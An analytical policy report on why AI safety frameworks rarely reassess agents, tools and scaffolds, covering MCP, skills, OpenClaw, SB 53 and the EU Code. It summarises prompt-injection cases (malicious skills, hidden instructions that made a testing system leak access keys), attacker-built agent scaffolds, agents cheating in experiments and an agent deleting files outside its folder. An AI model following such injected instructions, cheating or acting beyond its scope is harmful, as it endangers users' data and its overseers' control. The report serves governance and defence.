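Other product features also expanded. ChatGPT agent launched with connectors to a user's outside data and apps, and its terminal could make only limited requests to the internet. A year later, ChatGPT Work could run on a schedule, and dots soon followed with thousands of apps. Each expansion could seem modest compared with the previous product, but the difference between ChatGPT agent and dots is much larger. OpenAI made the case for adding up small steps when it discussed biology in July 2025, and that case applies equally well here.

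Release notes are mostly of limited help for tracking product and scaffolding changes. OpenAI's *GPT-6.1 Terra in ChatGPT Work, Codex, and the API* (2026), dated 26 October, covers which plans get a new model, where to select it and whether usage limits change. OpenAI also published an addendum to Astra's system card for this update, but the change was a new model in existing agents.

Anthropic was more open about the switch to auto mode in Claude Code, but the safety data it published didn't include an assessment of the agent against the thresholds in its framework.

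### What the AI Agent Index found

The AI Agent Index covers more agents, but only up to the end of 2025, before ChatGPT Work and dots. Staufer and colleagues chose 30 agents from 95 candidates. Each agent had to be able to plan towards a broad goal, make at least three tool calls by itself and change things on a computer. It also had to be available to the public, usable without programming skills and suitable for general tasks.

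An agent also needed at least one sign of wider importance: heavy public interest, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that had joined certain industry groups or safety commitments. The final list had 12 chat agents, five browser agents and 13 business platforms.

The researchers collected 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents from public sources, without testing the agents themselves. They found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact (about 56%). Developers published no internal safety results for 25 of the agents, and the researchers found no information about outside testing for 23. Developers reported capability benchmarks for nine.

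Staufer and colleagues list four agents with their own system cards: ChatGPT agent, Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Elsewhere in the same paper, they credit only ChatGPT agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use with a dedicated card, so the count depends on what qualifies. Claude Code was the only agent for which they found information in all eight safety fields.

Agents with more autonomy weren't reliably better documented. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that developers had disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of the 13 agents that operated at "frontier levels" of autonomy.

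Having a safety framework didn't guarantee a system card either. For half of the agents, developers referred to a safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Seven agents had system cards from the big AI companies that covered catastrophic risks. Staufer and colleagues think these cards aren't enough, because an agent's safety also depends on its planning, tools, memory and rules. Their index doesn't measure whether agents with more documents are safer.

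The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only 23% responded, and the researchers received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents. Silence could mean that a company had nothing to add, or that nobody there dealt with the request. The index therefore uses "none found" when the researchers saw no public information and "none" only when they could confirm that a feature was absent. Most of the gaps in its safety entries are marked "none found", so some of these agents may have had a thorough internal review that their developers never published.

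## Who reviews agents and tools that other companies build on a model?

OpenAI controlled the model, the scaffold and the default settings of both Atlas and dots, so it could review each product as a whole. For many other agents, one company trains the model, another writes the scaffold, several more supply the tools, and the customer decides what to connect. Each of them checks something, but usually nobody assesses the combined system for severe risks. None of the twelve frameworks explicitly lists a new scaffold from another company as a reason to reassess the model.

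### How an outside agent fits together

Suppose a small software company wants to sell the coding assistant but can't train a model. It pays a developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI for API access, writes its own scaffold, and connects it to tools that other companies run, such as a customer's bug tracker.

The connection often uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created for linking AI applications to tools and data sources. The tool maker runs an MCP server, a program that offers a list of tools. Each tool has a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of the inputs it accepts. Any scaffold that supports the protocol can use the tools, so the builder doesn't have to write a new connection for each one.

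When a programmer asks the assistant to fix the newest bug, the scaffold shows the model the bug tracker's tools. If the model requests the bug report, the scaffold fetches it from the bug tracker's server. The model developer never deals directly with the bug tracker, and the company that runs the bug tracker may not know which model receives its reports.

The tool maker can change its server at any time. If it added a tool for deleting bug reports, the assistant could gain the ability to delete them without any change to its model or scaffold. The tool maker can also influence the model through a tool's description, which the model reads when deciding what to do.

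Agents can also load skills, which are packages of instructions, sometimes with code, for a particular kind of task. A skill needs no server, and users can often download one from a public collection.

### What each company can see

| Party | What it can see | What it is best placed to check |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Whatever the scaffold sends to the model, including tool descriptions and results | Dangerous requests, patterns across many customers, and the most the model can do |
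| Agent builder | The scaffold's code and defaults and, if it hosts the agent, each run | Permissions, sandboxing and how features interact |
| Tool maker | The calls that reach its own server | Whether the tool does what its description promises |
| Customer | Its own accounts, data and logs | Which tools to connect and what they may do |

A model developer can see the most when people use its own apps. For connectors in Claude, Anthropic logs what the model sends to each tool and what comes back, and it holds the login credentials for remote connectors. When another company builds the agent, the developer sees a tool's output only if the scaffold passes it to the model. The developer can't see what a command does on the customer's computer, or what the tool maker does with the data it receives.

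A builder can also divide the work between models from several companies. Each developer then sees only part of the job, and that part may look harmless.

Customers can see much more of their own use if they set up logging. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes how the company uses logs from its staff's agents to see which tools and MCP servers the agents use and how often the network sandbox blocks a request. A small business that installs an agent on a laptop is unlikely to have a security team to read such logs.

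After releasing an open-weight model, the developer can't see how people use it, because anyone can download the weights, run them on a private computer and attach any scaffold. ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw’s Security Boundaries* (2026) summarises one user's experiment with a small model from Qwen, Alibaba's open-weight family, running on a Mac mini inside the agent OpenClaw. The agent read, changed and deleted files outside the folder assigned to it. This was a single informal test, but it illustrates the problem. No request reached Alibaba, so it had no traffic to monitor and no account to ban.

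### What developers check in their own directories

Anthropic and OpenAI both run directories where users can find outside tools, and both set conditions for a listing. Anthropic's Software Directory Policy requires listed software to comply with Anthropic's usage policy and forbids software that evades Claude's safety guardrails or sandbox. A tool's description must precisely match what the tool does. The software may not contain hidden instructions or tell Claude to fetch further behavioural instructions from elsewhere. It also may not extract data from Claude's memory, and it needs written permission to transfer money.

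OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* are similar. Developers must verify their identity, and a plugin may not override safeguards, conceal its behaviour or direct unauthorised transfers of data. Each operation the model can call must appear as a separate tool, so a developer can't submit one harmless-looking tool that runs whatever commands it receives later. OpenAI would have no way to review those commands.

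Both companies also require labels that show whether a tool only reads information or can do something destructive. The scaffold can use these labels to determine when to prompt the user for confirmation. This works only if developers label their tools honestly, and OpenAI warns that the labels don't replace access controls or human confirmation. According to Anthropic, missing labels are the most common problem with submissions to its directory and account for 30% of rejections.

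A connector's label indicates how closely Anthropic has reviewed it. Anthropic scans each submission automatically and by default lists it as "Community", which means nobody has reviewed it in depth. If another automatic assessment flags the connector as especially useful, reviewers may test each of its tools and mark it "Verified". Anthropic cautions that verification "isn't a security audit" and that the developer can change the tools afterwards. Users can also add a "Custom" connector that Anthropic hasn't reviewed at all.

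Usefulness is a strange basis for deciding which connectors to review closely for safety. A rarely used connector to laboratory equipment could matter more for severe risks than a popular one, though the choice makes sense if popular connectors expose the most people. Any listed connector can also be recommended in a chat, according to Anthropic's directory documentation, so a user may be encouraged to install a tool that no person has examined.

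Some customers do their own checks. On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, members can't use a directory connector until someone with permission adds it for the organisation. Dartmouth College reviews each Claude connector for security risk because it regards every connector as a new flow of data. Once a connector is approved, other users can install it without another review unless its scope changes. This rule specifies when a product change needs review more clearly than most of the frameworks do, though Dartmouth is checking for risks to its own data, not for mass harm.

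The directory rules have the same limit. Reviewers test whether a tool works as described, but an accurately described tool could still help someone cause serious harm. A well-built connector to a DNA-design program might pass every check, and neither set of rules requires reviewers to assess whether the program and the model together would cross a threshold for biological weapons. The directories also cover only tools for the developers' own products. A company that builds an agent on the API can connect it to any MCP server, listed or not.

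### Outside scaffolds in the frameworks

The frameworks deal with outside scaffolds mainly by trying to anticipate them in testing. If a much better scaffold appears after the test, the developer may learn of it, but none of the twelve frameworks lists this as a trigger for review. OpenAI and xAI mention new integrations, but only integrations into their own systems.

A powerful new outside scaffold might still count as a change in circumstances under Meta's framework, or as a material increase in risk from a model's use under OpenAI's newer one. Either clause would apply only if someone at the company noticed the scaffold and judged it important. Microsoft's tests, which run every six months, don't depend on that, and neither did Anthropic's old six-month rule.

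The safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) similarly applies to providers of the most capable general-purpose models "and not AI systems". Providers must keep monitoring a model after release, including within any systems they build on it themselves. The Code suggests checking software repositories and public forums as one of many possible ways to learn how others use a model.

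### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, was probably the most closely watched outside agent of 2026. It can run commands, hold passwords and install plugins, and users choose which model it runs on. Peter Steinberger started it as an experiment on his own computer and built it around Claude, but he joined OpenAI in February 2026.

*Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw's ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) reports that researchers at the security company Koi soon found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public skill collection, and that 335 of them seemed to come from one campaign. Another firm, Bitdefender, found that about 17% of the skills it analysed were malicious, according to Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42 explains that a malicious skill can work without exploiting a software flaw, because the agent follows the skill's instructions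 using its own access to files, commands and accounts.

Users also left agents open to the internet. Krebs on Security (2026) quoted a researcher who had found hundreds of exposed servers in a quick search. An intruder on one of these servers could read months of private messages and change what the agent showed its owner.

Between 10 January and 30 April, people filed 1,309 security reports about OpenClaw. The maintainers published 535 of them, about five a day, and closed 746 as invalid. They rejected 95 of the 109 reports that claimed a critical flaw. OpenClaw presents these figures as evidence that many reporters were seeking credit, with complaints that amounted to "the agent runs commands". That may well be right, but the maintainers were judging reports about their own software, and 535 accepted reports is still a lot. The flaws they fixed included ways around the sandbox and mistakes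 in how the agent asked for approval.

OpenClaw's defence is that its design assumes one trusted person per agent. In a February paper, *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. Steinberger objects to the paper because the researchers had switched off guardrails and sandboxing. He considers it part of the design that strangers who share an agent also share its access. This defence became harder to sustain in August. Version 2.0 added shared cloud sessions, in which several people can work with the same agent, and left a new sandbox for untrusted code off by default, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), a summary of an article in The Register.

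In September, the project reported the results of an audit by Trail of Bits, a security firm. The audit confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity and none critical, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), and the maintainers fixed everything that needed action. Some flaws arose because permissions didn't carry over correctly from one step of a job to the next. The auditors also stressed that a long-running agent must lose a permission as soon as the owner withdraws it, even mid-task. Testing the underlying model would not have found these flaws, because they were in OpenClaw's code.

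### How model developers responded to OpenClaw

Anthropic's best-known response was a billing change. In early April 2026, it stopped letting subscribers use their flat monthly plans for outside agents such as OpenClaw, though they could still pay per use. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, gave capacity as the reason, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026) reported that costs could rise as much as fiftyfold for some users. In May, Anthropic restored outside agents to its paid plans with a separate monthly credit, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026).

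Judging by users' posts in *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Google restricted some accounts that people had used through OpenClaw and later restored at least a few. The posts don't establish Google's reasons.

OpenAI worked directly with OpenClaw, which credits it with providing free computing power and a tool for finding security flaws. Steinberger now runs a team at OpenAI. The Trail of Bits audit was part of OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, a programme that helps open-source maintainers find and fix vulnerabilities. OpenAI has also described how it secures persistent agents like OpenClaw in-house, using sandboxes, automatic review of actions and a separate identity for each agent.

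So developers can do quite a lot about an outside agent when they want to. Anthropic changed the terms for thousands of users at short notice, and OpenAI helped arrange an expert audit. But Anthropic was managing demand, and the auditor, Trail of Bits, looked for ways an attacker could abuse the software. Neither response included an assessment of severe risk, such as whether OpenClaw made Claude or GPT models more useful for a large cyberattack.

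### Attackers who built their own agents

A model developer can also find out about a scaffold by catching someone who misuses it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a Chinese-speaking group used Claude to target roughly fifty organisations. The group broke into an education-technology company and a retailer, and took citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia.

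The group had built most of the features that the coding assistant gained in its five upgrades. A lead agent divided the work among many sub-agents. The scaffold saved target lists, stolen passwords and standing instructions, so each session could resume where the last one ended. Thirteen more agents gathered material from websites on a schedule, and the search for unknown software flaws continued while the operators were away. One part of that search found more than a dozen possible flaws in network equipment in one month.

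Other groups used much the same method. Anthropic had described it in November 2025 and attributed it to a suspected state-sponsored group. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the method among every type of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals, and noted that anyone could download similar attack scaffolds. The attackers used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models that customers already had. Anthropic's framework wouldn't have required a separate analysis of the method, because its rules compare one model with another.

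The case is good evidence for monitoring. Anthropic had never reviewed the group's scaffold, but could reconstruct it in some detail from the group's traffic, including the sub-agents and saved notes. It banned the accounts and added monitoring for related activity, but only after the break-ins. The published cases are ones that Anthropic caught and chose as especially notable, so they can't show how many similar operations it missed.

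Attackers can avoid bans and identity checks by using someone else's account. In another of Anthropic's cases, criminals stole an API key, the code that identifies a paying customer, and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A lone hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, using software that mixed his requests into the owners' normal traffic.

Criminals also target companies that build on models. One hid instructions in material that an AI company's automated testing system would read, and the system disclosed its access keys for several model developers. He then tried similar attacks on about thirty other AI companies in four days. He did not breach Anthropic's own systems, but the keys gave him paid access to models under other companies' names. A builder with weak security can therefore undermine a model developer's checks on who its customers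 are.

### Who should answer for the combination

There is a strong case that builders should be responsible for exposure and permissions. OpenClaw's maintainers chose to leave the sandbox off, and only someone working on its code could fix how permissions passed between steps. A model developer couldn't realistically make those checks for everyone. Just twenty optional tools allow more than a million combinations (2^20), and any toolmaker might change its tool the next day.

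It is much harder to argue that builders should test for severe risks. When OpenAI assessed ChatGPT agent, it used a version of the model without its usual refusals, specialists in biosafety, and trials with human participants. An outside builder normally has none of these, and giving thousands of companies unrestricted models to run the tests would be worrying. Many builders are also tiny, and most of OpenClaw's maintainers have other jobs. The group with the thirteen scheduled agents was also a builder, so a duty on builders would do nothing about the people most likely to cause severe harm.

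The model developer is the only plausible reviewer of severe capabilities for a model it hosts, because it has the tests, sees traffic from many customers and can cut off access. It could rerun its existing tests with a few of the most widely used outside scaffolds, and any unusual ones its monitoring finds, instead of examining every integration. Those tests would miss rare combinations, but they would be more realistic than tests with only the developer's own scaffold.

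Giving model developers more control would create a conflict of interest, because they sell agents that compete with the ones they would be reviewing. Steinberger accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's features into its own products and then shutting out the open-source alternative. He works for a competitor, and Anthropic's explanation about capacity is believable, given how heavily agents use a model. But if Anthropic could block an outside agent on safety grounds without publishing its evidence, builders couldn't tell whether it had acted because of a real danger or for business reasons.

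Strict rules for hosted models could also push some builders towards open-weight models. The developer of an open-weight model has its last chance to assess severe risk before release, when it has to guess what scaffolds people will attach for as long as copies exist. After release, builders and customers can still limit what their own agents can access, but nobody can withdraw the model from an attacker who has already downloaded it.

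## Why do most triggers concern models?

Release is a developer's last chance to act on the severe risks of an open-weight model. But most frameworks also use release as the main trigger for models that the developer hosts, even though it can change their products every day. Developers have rarely explained this choice directly. Anthropic has come closest, in its accounts of why it revised its policy.

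### A policy about scaling

In 2023, larger training runs were the most obvious source of new abilities, and most people used language models through a chat window. Anthropic later described its policy as "an internal forcing function" that would make safeguards a requirement for launching and training new models. Checks therefore made sense at the points where teams building models needed permission to continue.

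Training compute is also a practical trigger because a company decides how much to use before a training run starts. Anthropic could plan a round of tests for every fourfold rise in compute, but a memory feature has no comparable number.

This history explains only part of the boundary. Anthropic's original three-month rule already covered better tools, and Google DeepMind had a similar rule for fine-tuning. Both companies later dropped their schedules, so the present boundary partly results from decisions they made after agents arrived.

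Compute has also become a poorer guide to danger. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The independent experts who led the drafting of the *Safety & Security Chapter* of the EU's Code of Practice warned that this threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, and they suggested that the European Commission also explore thresholds that include capability. Their warning was about which models the rules should cover rather than when to retest a model, but if compute no longer singles out the most advanced models, it is also a weak signal that a system has become more dangerous.

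### Severe harms only

The frameworks cover a short list of catastrophic risks. In METR's comparison, the most common are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic said it wanted to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most and would handle other concerns elsewhere. Most product features, such as a new voice or a calendar view, have no plausible connection to any of these risks, so asking biosecurity specialists to review each one would waste their time.

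That is a good reason to ignore most features, but some product changes directly affect the risk of severe harm. For example, the definition of catastrophic risk in *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025) lists three ways a model could cause a catastrophic incident. One is by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

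Whether a person supervises the model depends largely on the product. The coding assistant's actions probably don't meet that description if a programmer approves each command, but the same model's actions might if it works overnight under the new permission default.

### Events that are easy to identify

A model release is easy to identify because it has a name and a date, and testers can tie their results to one set of weights. Product changes are harder to identify. A company can edit a prompt several times a day, or give a feature to 1% of users and withdraw it a week later. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect. The single sentence that increased cheating in Vaid's experiments would have looked trivial in a list of software changes.

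*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* raises a related concern, arguing that nobody can effectively enforce or comply with a rule about a category of products without some way to tell which products belong to it. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's main definitions every year, starting by January 2027, and to aim for definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that developers can apply before they train or deploy a model. Developers can easily apply a compute threshold early, but a rule about "material" changes in what an agent can reach would meet all three criteria less well.

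However, those criteria are for deciding which models and developers the law covers, not when a covered developer should repeat an assessment.

Large product launches are also easy to date. OpenAI announced dots on a particular day, and Anthropic announced when auto mode became the default. The difficulty of identifying changes is a reason to leave out small, continuous edits, but not launches that a company advertises. Model releases are also no longer especially rare, since OpenAI released new models in July, September, October and November 2026.

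### The cost of a full evaluation

Anthropic has given the most direct evidence that frequent testing can make tests worse. It reported that the three-day delay in its 2024 tests had let its teams improve their elicitation and get better results. It moved to a six-month interval to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation". A critical commentary, *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, called the new policy's promise to test "routinely" weaker than the original and asked for a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

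The most informative tests have also become slower. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests that its staff could run quickly, so those tests could no longer support a strong argument that the risk was low. Anthropic had supported a large laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because a more powerful model is available by the time such a long study ends.

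A company can't run a full evaluation for every change, as an invented example shows. Suppose an evaluation takes one team four weeks, and the company makes five product changes a week. Testing all 260 changes in a year would take 1,040 team-weeks, or 20 teams working without a break. If only four of those changes were large enough to matter, one team could test them in 16 weeks. The workload is therefore a strong reason to choose carefully what to test, but it doesn't justify testing only new models.

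A second review can also take less work than the first. Under the EU Code, a developer doesn't have to repeat parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate. For dots, OpenAI similarly carried over Astra's capability ratings and concentrated on behaviour and safeguards.

Anthropic's account is credible, but the company was explaining why it had relaxed its own rule. The account is a better argument for a longer interval between capability tests than for having no regular tests at all. Microsoft still promises to run benchmarks every six months, though these are lighter than Anthropic's full assessments were.

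### Commercial pressure and separate teams

Commercial pressure could also help explain why most triggers concern models. A review can delay a launch, and companies compete heavily on what their agents can do. But there is little public evidence that this pressure influenced the choice of triggers.

Competition openly shaped one important part of Anthropic's framework. Anthropic cited it when it stopped promising to meet its strictest safety standards regardless of what other companies did, arguing that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic also acknowledged that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities", but it was explaining why it needed a public list of safety goals, and the passage doesn't mention product reviews.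 Neither statement shows that Anthropic, or anyone else, left product changes out of a framework to launch them faster.

How companies divide work is another plausible cause. Product engineers usually decide how memory and permissions work, while safety researchers test models. If the researchers wrote the framework, they probably organised it around models. OpenAI divides its safety research by subject, which fits this explanation, but companies publish too little about their internal organisation for outsiders to confirm it.

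The EU Code suggests making senior managers responsible for the risks that their part of the business creates, and gives "Head of Product" as an example alongside "Head of Research". A different executive, with no responsibility for research or products, would monitor how these managers handle those risks.

### "Substantially modified" models in California

Company frameworks helped shape the laws, which now give companies a reason to keep the same structure. In SB 53, California's legislature described publishing a framework as an industry best practice that the major developers had already established. Anthropic endorsed the law partly because it turned existing voluntary practices into requirements. In an earlier proposal for a federal law, Anthropic had suggested that developers publish system cards when they deploy models and update the cards if the models are "substantially modified".

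SB 53 uses the same phrase in requiring developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, each large developer must describe in its framework how it decides when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

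JD Supra's compliance guide *California SB 53* advises developers to define "substantially modified" in their internal policies, and suggests fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and structural change as examples. The first two are forms of training. SB 53 also defines frontier models by their training, as those that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning. A scaffold doesn't add to that total. A developer could still decide that a major new scaffold makes a model "substantially modified", but the law doesn't clearly require it to.

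California's legislators had considered broader wording in an earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill counted giving a model access to tools or combining it with other software as ways of modifying it after training. That wording would have fitted the coding assistant's web tool much better.

SB 53 includes one duty that doesn't depend on a new or modified model. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A new scaffold for internal research could appear in the next summary if the developer had assessed it. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

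### Tools and integrations in the EU Code

The EU Code deals with product changes much more directly. Companies that sign it must update their report on a model if they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting its risks "has been materially undermined". The Code's examples of such grounds include a material change in the model's capabilities, propensities (how it tends to behave) or affordances, for instance through "access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute" (the computing power a model uses while it works). They also include a material change in the model's use or its "integrations into AI systems".

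An update requires a full risk assessment. If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that calls for an update, it must finish both the assessment and the report before it puts the change on the market.

The coding assistant's web tool counts as an additional tool. Sub-agents and background execution would probably increase inference compute, and the new permission default would change how people use the model. Any of these could require an assessment before launch if it materially undermined the developer's case for accepting the risks. A small feature on a model far below every threshold probably wouldn't require one.

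The Code's pre-launch deadline for updating a report applies to a deliberate change "to a model", so a company could argue that it doesn't cover a new scaffold. The company would then have to update its report only within "a reasonable amount of time" after realising that an update was necessary. This argument looks weak, because the Code lists extra tools as a way a model's affordances can change, and companies are supposed to interpret its rules in light of their purpose. But companies make the first judgement about which changes are material, as they do under their own frameworks.

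As written, the Code appears to go further than several company policies. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy compares one model with another, and Google DeepMind's test for a "substantial modification" requires an increase in capability. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework borrows from the Code but widens one exception. It lets OpenAI skip a six-monthly update if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, whereas the Code also requires the model's propensities and affordances to be unchanged. These comparisons don't show that any company is breaking the rules. Anthropic, for example, covers its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

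The Code is voluntary, but regulators will presume that a company that follows it complies with the AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies that don't sign have to show compliance in other ways. The Commission's AI Office can enforce the underlying rules from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for existing ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Companies must give the office their full model reports but don't have to publish them in full, so outsiders may not learn whether a new tool led to an update.

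### Which reasons justify the boundary?

Testing is expensive and the frameworks focus on severe harm, so it makes sense to examine only a few changes in depth. Many of those will be new models, since a new model can improve at many dangerous tasks at once. But both reasons support choosing changes by how much they could raise the risk, so they don't justify exempting a major change because the weights stayed the same. The better argument for that exemption is that testers have already tried the model with strong scaffolds. This argument holds for capability as long as the safety margin lasts.

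The early focus on training compute and the wording of SB 53 help explain how the boundary arose and why it persists, but they don't justify it. Commercial pressure and the separation of teams wouldn't justify it either, even if better evidence showed that they had contributed.

The EU Code also weakens the claim that product changes are too vague to put into a rule. After nine months of work and comments from AI companies, its drafters still named tools, inference compute and integrations. But the rule relies on the word "materially", which leaves regulators with the same problem of judgement that the companies' own frameworks have.

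## What do outside critics propose, and would it work?

Outside critics have proposed rules that would leave less to developers' judgement. Some would change what developers review or what triggers a review. Others would keep old assessments open to revision or make companies publish more. The most thorough proposal, from Apollo Research in 2023, would have covered all three of the coding assistant's releases, but Apollo deliberately left out cost. The plans to slow AI development that company leaders proposed in late 2026 mostly return to measuring models.

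### Reviewing systems instead of models

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can judge whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. A phishing email, for instance, is an ordinary email that links to a harmful page. The model writing the email has no access to that page, so it could reliably avoid helping with phishing only by refusing to write any emails.

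These critics conclude that defences against misuse should mostly sit outside the model, as email scanners do. They also want third parties to lead red-teaming, because a developer has little reason to build the most powerful hacking pipeline it can. If the pipeline worked, the company would have to admit that it was knowingly releasing a model useful to hackers. This is a problem for the frameworks' promise to test with the best available scaffolds, since the developer decides how much effort to put into the tests.

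Narayanan and Kapoor don't propose a review trigger, and they acknowledge that defences outside the model place a heavy burden on the rest of society. They limit their argument mainly to misuse and think it applies less strongly to accidents and prompt injection. That now looks too modest, because whether a hidden instruction does any damage depends heavily on which tools the assistant has and whether anyone approves its commands.

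Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures make sense at the model level and others at the level of the system or its setting. His point applies well to biological weapons. A model that can explain how to fix a failed virology experiment carries that ability into every product built on it, so testing for it again in each product would be wasteful. System reviews are therefore more convincing as an addition to model tests than as a replacement.

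The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a US think tank, published a proposal to rely less on rules for models and their uses, and more on rules for the companies that build them. For example, frontier rules might apply to any developer whose yearly spending on AI research or computing power passed a threshold, and would often focus on its procedures and activities. A company could then no longer argue that a new scaffold fell outside the law because it wasn't a "frontier model". But the law would still need to specify when a covered company must do another review, and a spending threshold could miss a small team with a very capable scaffold, such as OpenClaw's early maintainers.

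### Auditing every change in affordances

*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, written at Apollo Research by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, sets out a procedure for system review. Apollo tests models for dangerous behaviour. The unit of review is the AI system, including its prompts, its scaffolding and any database it searches.

They distinguish between a system's absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities. Absolute capabilities are everything it could do if given the right means. Contextual capabilities are what it can do now, with the means it has. Reachable capabilities also include what it could do with means it can obtain for itself. Their example is a model that can't add two six-digit numbers but can browse the web to find a calculator.

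Before its first upgrade, the coding assistant could probably have understood a public report on a security flaw, but it had no way to fetch one. Reading the report was an absolute capability but not yet a contextual one. The web tool made it contextual, and also let the assistant use any attack program it could find and download. Framework tests come close to measuring absolute capability because testers supply tools and remove refusals. A developer can therefore retest after such a launch, find the same score, and miss that the assistant customers use can now do more.

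Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit whenever a developer proposes to change a system's affordances. The audit would include a risk assessment, scenario planning and evaluations. It would cover changes to tools, interfaces, scaffolding, guardrails and how widely people can use the system. They suggest, as one guardrail, that an agent must ask a person before it goes online, spends money, starts copies of itself or runs code. Under this proposal, removing the coding assistant's approval prompts would call for an audit.

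Sharkey and colleagues also want a renewed audit when a developer changes a database that the system draws on, because new documents can teach a model new skills without training. They say auditing has to be constant if the system adds to the database as it works, though an auditor can check a fixed database once. A product's memory store grows in this way, and each customer has a different one, so constant auditing would mean automated checks on a very large amount of private data.

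They put safety and assurance ahead of cost and political viability, though they believe all their proposals "could and should be implemented in practice". Applying the rule literally would be very expensive. They say a change to a system prompt might be enough to warrant repeating an audit, and companies may edit prompts daily.

Sharkey and colleagues say that the amount of auditing should rise with a system's capabilities and affordances, so a calendar connector on a weak model might need only a brief check. Someone still has to decide how brief that check should be, but a developer that must check every change, even briefly, is more likely to notice an important one than a developer that first decides whether to check at all.

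### A short list of named changes

A less burdensome rule would apply the same principle to fewer changes. The developer would name in advance a few changes that always trigger a review, such as a new kind of tool, memory across sessions, longer unattended runs or fewer approvals. It could draw these from Sharkey and colleagues' categories, and the EU Code already lets companies define trigger points by affordances or user access. Meta names tools and scaffolding in its framework, but only where they materially increase dangerous capabilities. Under a stricter trigger, the change itself would start the review, and staff would then assess whether it was material.

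The list needs limits that staff can apply without a debate. For example, a company could require a review whenever it doubled the time an agent may run unattended. But a product team could then raise that time from one hour to 1.9 hours and later to 3.6 without triggering a review, because neither increase doubles it. Measuring from the last full review would prevent this, much as Google DeepMind compares each new checkpoint with the last one it fully assessed.

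The more serious objection is that a list covers only what its writers thought of. In Vaid's experiments, a sentence made agents cheat, and a list of new tools, permissions and longer runs would not have covered it. A list would also have missed the lack of biology classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms, because no later change caused that gap. A company would still need to test the whole system periodically to find problems that no listed change had introduced.

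### Keeping the safety argument live

Google DeepMind already requires a safety case (a reasoned argument that the risk is acceptable) for models at its Critical levels. In most other industries, engineers write safety cases before deployment and rarely revise them afterwards, because revision is slow and expensive.

In *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, Carmen Cârlan and colleagues propose using methods from the self-driving car industry to keep a safety case current. The developer links claims in the case to indicators it can monitor while the system is in use. If an indicator crosses a set limit, staff review the linked claim and reopen that part of the case.

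Suppose the coding assistant's safety case rests partly on the claim that a person approves every command. The indicator could be the share of commands with a recorded approval, with a minimum of 99%. When the new default arrives on 10 June, that share might fall to 20% within days, which would reopen the case even if the product team had never told the safety team about the launch. It would be better if the team could compare a planned change with the list of claims before release. OpenAI already has about half of this proposal in place, because it has to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might fail, but it lacks the monitoring.

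This approach suits weakened safeguards especially well, because the trigger is a failed assumption rather than a higher test score. It also avoids work on changes that don't affect the argument. Most of the developer's work comes at the start, when staff have to write down every assumption and find something measurable for each.

An indicator can also mislead. On Anthropic's contractor platforms, a count of flagged requests would have stayed at zero for eleven months because logging and blocking were both off, and that might have seemed reassuring. To help, an indicator would have had to track whether the classifiers were running, and someone would have had to remember that the platforms existed.

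Another difficulty, according to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), is that developers and regulators still have to build enough capacity to review the cases. Software can report that a claim has failed, but experts have to judge the consequences, and reopening a case every week could wear them out.

### A system card for each agent

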